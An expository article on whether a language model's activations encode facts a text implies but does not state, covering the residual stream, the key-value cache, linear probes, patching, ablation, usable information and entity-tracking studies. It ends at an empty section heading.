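# Whether a Language Model's Internal State Keeps Information the Text Never States

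## What "never stated" and "kept" mean in a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability of each possible next token. To do this, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers want to know whether the activations carry information only about the words themselves or also about things a reader would infer from them. They also want to know whether the model makes such inferences while it reads, so that the results are ready for later use, or only when a question requires them.

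A two-sentence text might read, "Janet bought a top and gave it to Jack. He blew out the candles on his cake." The text states that Janet bought a top. It entails, but doesn't state, that she no longer has it. *Language Models as World Models*, a lecture by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas (2024), gives the same kind of example: if A gives B to C, it follows logically that A no longer has B, even though the text doesn't say so. The text also makes it likely, but not certain, that it is Jack's birthday and that he is a child. He could be an adult. Implied information includes both what is entailed and what is likely, but the two need different checks, because the text settles who has the top, while only someone who knows Jack can confirm his age.

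The text doesn't state the colour of the top. Andreas stresses that a representation of a situation should leave such details unspecified, since a purple top fits the story as well as any other. But a model that continues the story may have to name a colour, and it could write "red" in one run and "green" in the next. The colour is then a run-specific choice, like a secret number in a guessing game.

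A reader of the two sentences also uses outside knowledge, for instance that candles on a cake go with birthdays. A model has such regularities in its weights, the numbers that are set in training and then stay the same for every text. "Jack has this top" is not in the weights. If the model represents it at all, it does so in activations, which it computes anew for each text. But activations can also contain facts that the model didn't get from the text. Andreas and his colleagues could read facts about Sundar Pichai, such as his employer, from the activations at his name, with no other text around it. In one older, fairly small model, activations at the name "Anita" pointed to "nurse" however much biography the researchers supplied.

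### The path of one token

Suppose the model has reached the token "it" in "gave it to Jack". It first looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers that is the same in every text. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,560 entries. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, and each makes two additions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them as

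$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\leq i}^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

Here $x_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $X_{\leq i}$ stands for the vectors at all positions up to and including $i$.

The first addition comes from attention, which consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a query from the vector at "it" and compares the query with a key at each position so far. The better a key matches, the more weight its position gets. Each position also has a value, another vector computed from the residual stream there. The head sums the values in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the stream at "it". If the query at "it" matches the key at "top", the vector at "it" will carry some information about the top from then on. The second addition comes from the feed-forward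 network, which at each position uses only the vector there.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program that runs the model uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process at the next position. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel that carries information between parts of the model across layers and positions.

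### Why earlier positions stay as they are

The "$\leq i$" in the formula means that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The vector at position $t$ therefore depends only on tokens 1 to $t$, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes, and later tokens cannot change it. When the model reads "gave it to Jack", the vectors at "Janet" and "top" are already final, so they cannot reflect that the top has changed hands. The activations at "it" are the first that could encode that Janet has given the top away, and those at "Jack" are the first that could encode that Jack has it. Either fact might also enter much later, or not at all.

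In encoder-decoder models, the early words of an input can attend to later ones. Andreas's early experiments used these models, and his group could read the final contents of a beaker from the model's internal state at the words that first described it, which came before any pouring in the text. This is impossible in the decoder-only models that now dominate, because early words can't attend to later ones, unless the opening already makes the outcome predictable.

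Keys and values at earlier positions never change, so the program saves them in the key-value cache instead of computing them again. NVIDIA's *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems* explains that the cache gains new entries across all layers and heads with every token. In Gemma 3 4B, each token adds a key and a value of 256 numbers each for each of 4 heads in each of 34 layers. At 2 bytes a number, that is about 136 kilobytes per token. The cache holds only numbers, not text. Computation at later tokens gets information about earlier tokens only from this cache, so if the model keeps an inference about Jack and the top, the cache must contain it.

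### What happens when someone deletes the cache

With fixed weights, everything described so far is arithmetic on the tokens. Chance enters only when the program picks the next token. Running the same text through the model again therefore rebuilds a deleted cache. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* on six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They had each model generate 30 tokens twice, once with the cache and once without it, reprocessing the entire text at every step. They always took the highest-scoring token to exclude chance. All six models produced identical output both times, and reprocessing took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

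Two runs with the same text so far have the same activations, apart from rounding differences if the hardware adds numbers in a different order. The activations therefore cannot yet determine a choice that could still differ between the runs.

Conversely, the activations determine the text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for models with randomly initialised weights and ordinary training, two different prompts give different vectors at the last token with probability one. They also compared 100,000 prompts pairwise, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same vector in any model they tested. Given the vectors at all positions of one layer of GPT-2 Small, their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, in 28 seconds on average.

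If the exact words can be recovered from the activations, an unlimited decoder with enough time could also recover everything the words entail. That information is therefore guaranteed to be present in this sense, whether or not the model has inferred it. For example, a vector could contain enough information to work out who has the top even if the model hasn't done so.

Qasim and colleagues go a step further than rereading, and their title claim needs some unpacking. They saved the residual stream as it entered each layer and rebuilt that layer's keys and values from it:

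$$K_p^{(l)} = R_p\,\bar{h}_p^{(l)} W_k^{(l)}, \qquad V_p^{(l)} = \bar{h}_p^{(l)} W_v^{(l)}$$

In this notation $\bar{h}_p^{(l)}$ is the rescaled residual vector at position $p$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ are fixed weight matrices, and $R_p$ is a rotation that encodes the position. In every layer with full attention the rebuilt numbers exactly matched the cached ones, almost necessarily, since the model computes the cached numbers by these same operations. The mismatch appeared in Gemma 3 4B, where 29 of the 34 layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens and encode positions relative to that window. In those layers the values matched but the keys did not, and when the researchers ran Gemma without a cache, layer by layer, its accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, close to guessing. Gemma had passed the plain rereading test, so this failure of the shortcut does not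 contradict the principle that the text determines the state. The researchers tested no model larger than 4 billion parameters and no mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward parts). Newer hybrid designs add recurrent layers, and *CacheFlow* (2026) notes that the saved state of these layers has a different size and different rules for recomputing it.

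The equations rebuild a layer's keys and values from the residual stream at that same layer. The paper also proposes saving just one vector per token for the whole model, which for Gemma takes 5 kilobytes instead of 136. This can work only if the model reruns the layers between the saved vector and the keys and values being rebuilt. If the saved vector is the one at the bottom, it is the token's embedding, and rebuilding the cache means processing the text again.

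So the cache is redundant in the sense that it adds no content to the residual stream, which is itself determined by the tokens and weights. The model may still use intermediate results. When it processes the story again after the cache is deleted, it repeats the same computation at each position. If it computed at "Jack" that Jack has the top, it will do so again, and the computation for a later question will use that result as before. The output will be identical whether or not the model computed this at "Jack", so we still need to find out at which position, and when, it works out who has the top.

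### Probing, patching and ablating

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To look for the owner of the top, they would collect many short stories in which an object does or does not change hands, run the model on each, and save the vector $x$ at a chosen layer and position, such as the full stop. Training then finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive when the first person still has the object and negative otherwise. The language model stays frozen, and the probe is scored only on stories it was not trained on. Researchers keep the probe simple because, as Andreas points out, a deep network in its place might learn to parse the stories on its own, and its success would then be no evidence about the language model. Ferrando and colleagues stress that even an accurate linear probe shows only a correlation, not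 that the model uses the information the probe finds.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites some activations with the saved ones. If the model now favours "Paris" over "Rome", the copied activations carry information that distinguishes the landmarks. The test doesn't detect information the prompts share, such as that both are English sentences about places. Copying from a run with the right behaviour into one without it shows which activations are enough to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way shows which ones the model needs, and these can differ.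 *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere, but that doesn't always follow. If the model needs two components at once, restoring either one alone changes nothing, though both carry part of the information.

Ablation removes activations instead of exchanging them. The experimenter replaces them with zeros, or with their average over many texts, and checks what the model can no longer do. This is the least precise of these tools, because a vector holds many things at once and ablation deletes all of them. Zeros may also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so that it fails for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Other components can also compensate for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which they made up about 70% of the removed component's effect. A small drop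 in performance after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component was unimportant.

### Stored, recomputed, or something in between

A shortened story with a question added might read, "Janet bought a top and gave it to Jack. Who has the top now?" An implied fact, here that Jack has the top, counts as stored if the model computes it at a position before the question and later positions use that result. It counts as recomputed on demand if the earlier positions supply only what the model kept about the original words, and the model combines that information at the question or the answer.

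Patching can test this with a second story that differs in one word, "Janet bought a top and showed it to Jack", after which Janet still has the top. The model is run on both stories, and both caches are saved. Before the question is added, they are combined into a mixed cache, with the entries at "it to Jack" and the full stop from the "showed" story and all others, including those at the verb, from the "gave" story. If the model now answers "Janet", its answer relied on information stored at the later words of the story. If it still answers "Jack", and changes its answer only when the entries at the verb come from the "showed" story, then the model used those entries to infer who had the top while processing the question. The caches have to be mixed after the model has processed both stories, because a change made at the verb during processing would also affect the entries at "Jack", making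 the two cases look alike.

The first outcome still doesn't quite prove storage. The entries at "Jack" may hold the finished result, that Janet has the top, or just a copy of the word "showed" that attention carried forward a few positions. Several other possibilities fall between these and fit neither definition well. At "it", the model might work out only that the word refers to the top. Or it might mark Jack as the receiver of something and look up what he received only when the question is asked. Such a pointer or partial result adds information to the words but doesn't contain the full answer. Mixing caches could then shift the model's answer partway, or only when several positions change together.

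Andreas suspects that much of what probes find is of this intermediate sort. When a listener asked how he knew that a probe detects a particular state and not something correlated with it, he raised a deeper worry, that the probes might be reading a pile of everything the text had said about an object. He thought the model probably does keep, with each object, roughly the most recent text about it and what that text implies. He added that these piles are structured, sit at particular positions and affect what the model writes. To answer a question about Jack, the model could find such a pile at once but would still have to work out from it who has the top.

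## Telling an inference from an echo of the words

Suppose a linear probe correctly predicts from the activations at the end of the story that Jack has the top. The model may have inferred this while reading. But the activations may only preserve "gave", "it" and "Jack" well enough for the probe to infer it, in which case the result is an echo of the words. Probe accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, and information theory explains why.

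### Why activations can't hold more than the text

Mutual information, as Claude Shannon defined it, measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Let $X$ be the text, $Y$ the property (who has the top) and $R$ the activations. With fixed weights the model computes $R$ from $X$ alone, and by the data-processing inequality no such computation can add information about $Y$:

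$$I(R;Y) \leq I(X;Y)$$

The facts in the weights don't change this. Shannon's measure assumes an ideal reader who has unlimited computing time and already knows how texts relate to owners, so the weights' facts about giving and showing would add nothing to what this reader knows.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the inequality to BERT, an older Google model in which every word can attend to the whole sentence. They assumed that no two sentences produce the same vectors, much as Nikolaou and colleagues later proved for prompts in decoder-only models. The activations then determine the sentence, so the two sides of the inequality are equal and BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Researchers would learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about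 the activations. Pimentel and colleagues also argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because a weaker probe only gives a looser lower bound on the mutual information. The mutual information is the same whether the activations encode a property or the probe has learned to compute it.

Their own measurements show how far real probes are from ideal readers. They trained deep networks to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, once from BERT's activations and once from fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. BERT's activations gave more information in only five languages, and the gain was at most 8.8% of the total uncertainty. In the other six, the estimated gain was negative. The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's vector at a word also determines which word it is. The researchers attributed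 the negative estimates to limited training data and called for a proper definition of how easy information is to extract.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had just proposed such a definition. They replace the ideal reader with a limited set of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, for example all linear probes. Each predictor $f$ takes an input $x$ and gives a probability to every possible value of $Y$. The uncertainty that remains is the average surprise of the best predictor in the set:

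$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ be the uncertainty that remains when the predictors get no input at all. Usable information is how far the input $X$ lowers it:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information again. With a smaller set, computation can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. A reader with unlimited computing time would learn nothing more from the plain text than from the encrypted one, but any realistic reader can predict the topic from the plain text and can hardly do so from the encrypted one. They describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disagrees, since decryption creates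 no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording, because the inequality concerns Shannon information, not what limited readers can use. A representation can also have high total information but little that a simple predictor can use, if it encodes a property in a highly nonlinear way, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out.

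In this sense, a model can add something to the text. If it infers that Jack has the top and writes the result into the residual stream along one direction, the linearly usable information about the owner increases, though the total information stays the same. But the usable information also increases if attention merely copies "gave" from an earlier position to the one where the probe reads. Researchers therefore need to measure how much usable information the activations provide beyond what the words already provide.

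Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended usable information in this way. With a word baseline $B$, such as the embedding of a word before any context enters, they define

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \,|\, B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|B,R)$$

To estimate it, they train one probe on the baseline and the activations side by side, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activations. They then take the difference in performance between the two.

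In an invented example, Janet ends up with the top in half of a large set of stories and Jack in the other half, so someone who hasn't read the story faces 1 bit of uncertainty, as with a coin toss. A linear probe given only the words reduces this to 0.60 bits, which corresponds to giving the true owner a probability of about 66% (a geometric mean over stories). A linear probe given both the words and the activations reduces it to 0.35 bits, or about 78%. The activations therefore contribute 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 bits beyond the words.

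Many studies instead train one probe on the activations alone and another on the words alone, then compare them. Suppose that in the same invented data the activations alone leave 0.70 bits of uncertainty. They then seem to contain 0.10 bits less information than the words, and the comparison misses the 0.25 bits they would add to the words. This can happen when later layers have partly dropped the original words but hold something new. Hewitt and colleagues found a mild case in ELMo, an older recurrent language model. In the plain comparison, the advantage over the embedding for predicting parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.16 in the second. After conditioning on the embedding, the values were 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent loss was of information the embedding already contained.

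If $B$ is only the embedding of "Jack", a copy of "gave" in the activations at "Jack" counts as a gain. Including every word of the story in $B$ prevents this. Even then, a gain shows only that the model has combined the words in a way that a linear probe can't. The model might have identified the verb's subject without working out who owns what.

### What the controls exclude

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a cruder worry, that the probe has memorised the answers. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, so that "cat" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared, and trained the same probes on these tags as on the real ones. ELMo could not have learned the random tags in training, so a probe can succeed on them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on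 the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the more complex one. Adding the hidden layer improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so it mainly made the probe better at memorising.

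High selectivity doesn't exclude an echo, though. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property, but most words have one usual part of speech, which the embedding may already encode before the model has processed any context. Pimentel and colleagues object to the control itself, because a lookup table would solve it best and memorisation is a normal part of knowing a language. The new probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. It seems safer to use selectivity to compare activations under the same probe than to compare different kinds of probe.

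Random control labels also have to let a probe use any shortcut that the real labels allow. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from earlier in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives every activation from the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which leaves the success rate there unchanged. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this shuffled control, so they use information besides position.

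Word baselines test for an echo more directly. A probe on the embedding layer uses the word at one position without context, and a bag-of-words probe uses all the words without their order. If either does as well as the probe on the activations, that probe's accuracy is not evidence of an inference. Verbalizers, which turn activations into descriptions, need a text-only baseline for the same reason. For stories about objects in boxes, researchers can add a probe for whether the text has mentioned the object at all.

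An even better test uses texts whose words alone don't reveal the answer. "Janet gave the top to Jack" and "Jack gave the top to Janet" contain the same words but imply different owners, so a bag-of-words probe is right half the time. But the owner is always the person named second, and a probe could learn that. Adding "Janet got the top from Jack" and "Jack got the top from Janet" removes this cue, because predicting the owner now requires both the verb and the order of the names. If the activations kept verb and order only as separate features, a linear probe would stay at chance.

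Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used a simpler design of this kind with Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Each text lists six pairs of an entity and a task word, followed by distractor words and a question about one of the entities. The pairs change from text to text. A probe that detects only which six task words are present would be right one time in six, or 16.7%. By the end of training, probes reached 65% to 71% in the tested models with at least 1 billion parameters, but ended at or barely above that baseline in the two smallest models. The mere presence of a word can't explain the larger models' results. The results aren't evidence of an inference, however, because the text states every pair and the researchers probed at the end of the question, when the model already needed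 the answer.

Another check is to train the probe on one wording and test it on another. A probe that relies on the word "gave" should fail on "handed over". Testing in Spanish changes the wording more, but a multilingual model may give "gave" and its translation similar embeddings, so the embedding-layer probe must also be tested in Spanish. Failure is harder to interpret than success, since the model may encode the same inference differently in the new text. For example, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that on texts with their standard wording, a probe named the correct word in 225 of the 272 cases that the fully trained 1.4-billion-parameter model got wrong. In a separate experiment with new wording at test time, the probe was right on only 14.0% of the model's errors. But this probe had just 20 training examples per class and used the final layer instead of the best one, so the change of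 wording may not explain the whole drop.

The remaining control is an untrained model with the same architecture and random weights. Hewitt and Liang mention baselines with random representations as a complement to their own control. An untrained transformer still mixes information between positions, and its activations still determine the text, but it has learned nothing about ownership. If the probe does equally well on both models, training has added nothing that the probe could detect. If it does better on the trained model, the reason may still be that training improved the embeddings, so the word baselines are needed as well.

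### An example: which words a speaker will stress

Plain written English doesn't mark spoken emphasis, which makes it a good test case. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, used audiobook recordings in which software had computed the prominence of each word from pitch, loudness and duration. The labels have three levels, from non-prominent to very prominent. The researchers trained linear probes on about 2.1 million words and tested them on about 90,000 words from other speakers, choosing the best layer on separate data. These are the test results for Qwen3.8 27B, an open model with about 28 billion parameters:

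| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common label overall | 48.0% |
| Most common label for each word | 62.0% |
| Linear probe on the embedding layer | 62.9% |
| Linear probe on the best layer | 66.7% |
| Asking the model, no examples | 58.6% |
| Asking the model, 500 examples | 62.0% |

Most of the 66.7% is an echo, meaning that the word alone predicts it. For example, "the" is rarely prominent. Context adds 3.8 points, the difference between the embedding layer and the best layer.

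These 3.8 points look small, but the text leaves a lot open. When two people read the same text aloud, their words had the same label only 63.8% of the time. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis derive from this how well any text-based method could do. Let $p_l$ be the probability of label $l$ given the text. Two independent readers agree with probability $\sum_l p_l^2$, while the best possible guess is right with probability $\max_l p_l$, and

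$$\sum_l p_l^2 \;\leq\; \max_l p_l \;\leq\; \sqrt{\sum_l p_l^2}$$

A perfect text-based method would therefore score between 63.8% and 79.9%. The rest depends on the reader and can't be inferred from the text.

To isolate the effect of context, the researchers also compared different occurrences of the same word. They took 948 words that were prominent in some sentences and not in others, and measured how often each method gave a prominent occurrence a higher score than a non-prominent one. Guessing gives 0.50. The probe on the embedding layer scored 0.52, as expected, because it can't tell the occurrences apart. The probe on the best layer scored 0.69. A classifier that knew only the word's position in the sentence scored 0.54, so position explains little of the gain. Some of the gain may still come from copies of neighbouring words. A linear probe with the neighbours' embeddings as its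 baseline would test this.

Most of the model's measured advantage disappears with a stronger probe. The researchers trained a recurrent network that reads the vectors of the whole sentence in order. It reached 67.8% on Qwen's best layer, 66.5% on its embedding layer, and 66.6% on random vectors, one for each word. The network could learn from the labels most of what the language model had computed about context. In Pimentel and colleagues' terms, the words already contained the information, and in Xu and colleagues' terms, the language model had made it usable for a linear probe. The linear comparison is more informative about what the model has inferred, because a linear probe can't itself process the context.

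Qwen did worse when the researchers asked it directly. Even with 500 examples in the prompt, it only matched the method of giving each word its most common label. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3 did slightly worse, scoring between 59.4% and 60.5%. GPT-4o gave the highest level to the last word of an utterance 81.4% of the time, compared with 31.9% in the recordings. The model seems to follow a rule of thumb about where the main accent of a sentence falls.

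When a probe is correct but the model's answer is wrong, the information wasn't necessarily lost before the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha construct a counterexample with two possible answers, 0 and 1. The model's score for answer 0 is always 0, and its score for answer 1 is −2 if 0 is correct and −1 if 1 is correct. The model always answers 0, but the correct answer can always be worked out from its scores. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked for a similar effect by training a small classifier on the probabilities that Qwen gave to the three labels. This raised accuracy only from 62.0% to 62.3%. The answers also reflected some context. They scored 0.63 in the comparison of occurrences, compared with 0.52 for the embedding layer and 0.69 for the best layer. The researchers favor the explanation that the model reports a generally plausible reading of the sentence, while the labels record how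 one person read it. They didn't test whether the model uses the information that the probe found.

### Readable and used

A model's internal state can encode a property that the model doesn't use. An earlier layer may have used it and left it in the residual stream, or it may be correlated with something that later layers do use. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, ranks claims about representation from weak (a correlated signal can be extracted) to strong (editing that signal steers the model). Probe results on new data of the same kind support only the weak claim.

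In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model needs a property by removing it. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's activations, then deleted the directions the classifier used by projecting every activation onto the remaining dimensions. They repeated this with new classifiers until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations.

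Deleting directions damages the model regardless of what they contain, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. In another control, they gave the true value of the property back to the model and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage.

With the words of the sentence visible, BERT's last layer predicted each word with about 94% accuracy. A probe could read broad part-of-speech categories there with 92.3% accuracy. Removing those categories cut word prediction to 61.9%, while removing random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Putting the categories back fully restored accuracy. A probe could also detect whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. But removing this information changed word prediction only from 94.0% to 94.2%,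 so the model evidently didn't need it at that point.

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing that property hurt BERT's predictions. They tested only six properties, so this is weak evidence about the relation in general, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to refute the assumption that a model must use any property a probe can read. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in some way. The researchers suggest that an earlier layer may have used them, and when the word BERT had to predict was hidden, removing phrase ends did lower accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.2%. The method also removes only what a linear classifier can find, so the model might still use information about the same property that is encoded nonlinearly.

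Steering tests a property by adding it instead of deleting it. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) followed six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, through eight checkpoints. At each checkpoint, Xun used a linear probe to identify the correct answer to simple prompts, then added the probe's direction to the activations to see whether this made the model favour that answer more. In all six models, the probe was almost perfect from step 1,000 of about 143,000 onwards. At step 1,000, the scores the largest model gave to its own answers separated right from wrong barely better than chance. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, adding the probe's direction had no more effect than adding random directions of the same length. In four of the others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it made the correct answer less likely. The only significant improvement was in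 the largest model at step 8,000, and it was gone by step 16,000.

Xun concludes that properties become readable before they become causal. The numbers fit that conclusion, but the earliest checkpoint is step 1,000, so the study includes no untrained model. A near-perfect probe on a model that can hardly answer the questions may well be picking up the wording of the prompt, which would explain why pushing along the probe's direction does nothing. The largest effect in the study was also smaller than its noise level for the two largest models. The tasks were narrow, and by Xun's own rules a repetition on two models from another family is only weak support.

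Ravulapalli and Chadha's steering experiments on the same model family suggest a different explanation. They pushed the activation away from the model's wrong answer and towards another one, with an edit half as long as the activation itself. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, pushing towards the answer that the probe had decoded corrected 3 of 324 errors at step 1,000, 56 of 298 at step 8,000 and 174 of 271 at the end of training. The model could already respond to such an edit early in training. When the researchers supplied the correct answer as the target at step 8,000, the edit corrected 239 of the 298 errors, compared with 12 for a random direction of the same length. The later improvement, which alone would support Xun's ordering, may therefore come largely from probes choosing the right target more often, although the researchers can't separate this from a change in the model's sensitivity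 using the saved data.

Even a successful edit of this kind shows only that later layers respond when someone pushes the activation strongly in a certain direction. The unmodified model may reach its answers in another way, as Ravulapalli and Chadha themselves point out.

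## Probes for facts the text implies but does not state

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) combines a probe with an edit to study facts that a text entails but does not state. In one example, a chest contains only an old key, and the next sentence is "You pick up the key," which leaves the chest empty. The story would not make sense if the player then took an apple from the chest, so keeping track of the chest's contents should help a model predict the text.

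### Beakers, chests and keys

The texts came from two small worlds, Alchemy and TextWorld. An Alchemy text first lists the contents of seven beakers in a fixed form, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", then gives human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing. A reader can calculate the final contents exactly. The TextWorld program generates simple text adventures with doors, keys and containers. The truth of some statements about a game remains unknown, because the player may not have explored every room.

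The models were BART and T5, encoder-decoder models with 139 million and 220 million parameters. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on one of the worlds, training it further to predict either the next instruction or the next move and the game's response. Then they froze the model and trained a linear probe on the vectors from its encoder, the half that processes the input.

The probe judges one statement $\phi$ at a time, for example that the chest is open. The researchers run the statement through the same encoder and average the resulting vectors into $e(\phi)$. They also average the vectors at the words for the chest in the story into $h$. In TextWorld, the probe then computes

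$$\text{score}(\phi) = e(\phi)^{\top} W h + b$$

with a separate $W$ and $b$ for "true", "false" and "unknown", and the highest score wins. The Alchemy probe works similarly but picks the best-matching contents for each beaker. These are the shares of correct results:

| Method | Alchemy, single beakers | Alchemy, complete states | TextWorld, single entities or pairs | TextWorld, complete states |
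|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Probe on T5 without fine-tuning | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Best probe on a network with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Most common final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

A complete state counts as correct only if the probe gets every statement about every entity right. If a probe is right about each beaker 75.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all seven right only 14% of the time, which is almost exactly T5's result. Li and colleagues give 53.8% as their best case for complete states, but T5 reached 58.6% in TextWorld when the probe used only the last mention of each entity.

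The gain over the baselines in Alchemy looks modest because many beakers never change and the text states their contents. The error analysis for BART is more informative because it separates these beakers from the ones that change. The probe was wrong about 13.3% of the unchanged beakers and 44.6% of the changed ones. It was therefore right about 55.4% of the changed beakers, all of which it would have got wrong by copying the opening description. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses, since 63.2% of the probe's errors were calling a beaker empty when it wasn't.

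The result also depends on how the probe receives the statement. The researchers replaced the model's own encoding of the sentence with a plain list of numbers for the beaker and its colours, and trained a small network to process the list. BART's score fell from 75.0% to 45.7%, which is worse than assuming that nothing changed. The linear relation therefore holds between two of the model's own encodings, and is harder to find between its activations and a neutral description of the facts. A BART decoder trained to write out the final state recovered 53.5% of complete Alchemy states from the encoder's vectors, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe, but a decoder is powerful enough to work out part of the answer from the encoded instructions.

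### What the encoder and the fine-tuning contribute

In Alchemy, the probe predicted a beaker's final contents best from the words that first described that beaker, especially the colour word. From the description of any other beaker, it did little better than the 32.4% achieved by guessing the most common state. In TextWorld, it mattered much less which words the probe read. When it judged statements about one entity from the words for another, the share of states it recovered completely fell only from 53.8% to 50.4% for T5 and stayed at 50.2% for BART.

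The opening words can hold a final state only because they can attend to later words in these encoders. Li and colleagues' results therefore can't show whether a model updates a record as it reads, because the encoder processes the whole text at once and has no earlier version to update.

The training task also limits the conclusion. Predicting the next instruction requires information about what the beakers currently contain, so the encoder computes the state exactly when the task requires it. Fine-tuning isn't the only source of this ability, since T5 did almost as well on single beakers without fine-tuning. But even that result shows only that the state is present before the probe is applied. It doesn't show that the model computes the state when it isn't useful for the model's task.

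To test whether the decoder uses this information, the researchers wrote two texts with the same seven beakers. The first text ends with someone draining the first beaker completely, and the second text ends with someone draining the second beaker. The researchers encoded both texts, then replaced the first text's vectors at the description of the second beaker with those from the second text. If the vectors encode the beakers' current state, this mixture should represent both beakers as empty. With the mixture, 75.4% of the instructions that T5 wrote were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unmixed encodings. For BART the figures were 57.7%, 20.4% and 16.1%. The copied vectors may encode that the second beaker is empty or only that someone drained it, and either could keep the decoder from draining it again.

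Toshniwal (2022), in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, got a very different result with BART. He had the fine-tuned model choose the most probable next instruction from a list of possible and impossible ones. In 100 tests, it chose a possible instruction 48% of the time, compared with about 46% for random choice. When he also trained the model to write out the contents of the beakers, this rose to 70%. He concluded that the original model had probably not learned to use the state of the beakers, even if it represented that state.

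The two studies may not conflict. Li and colleagues ran their edit on Alchemy texts that a program generated from templates, and on such texts the BART probe scored 88.2% per beaker instead of 75.0%. The edit also involved the simplest change, a beaker that had just been emptied. BART may use the state in such easy cases and fail with looser human instructions. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), a later study of objects in boxes, also seems to conflict with the 2021 findings.

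### A board that appears only as a list of moves

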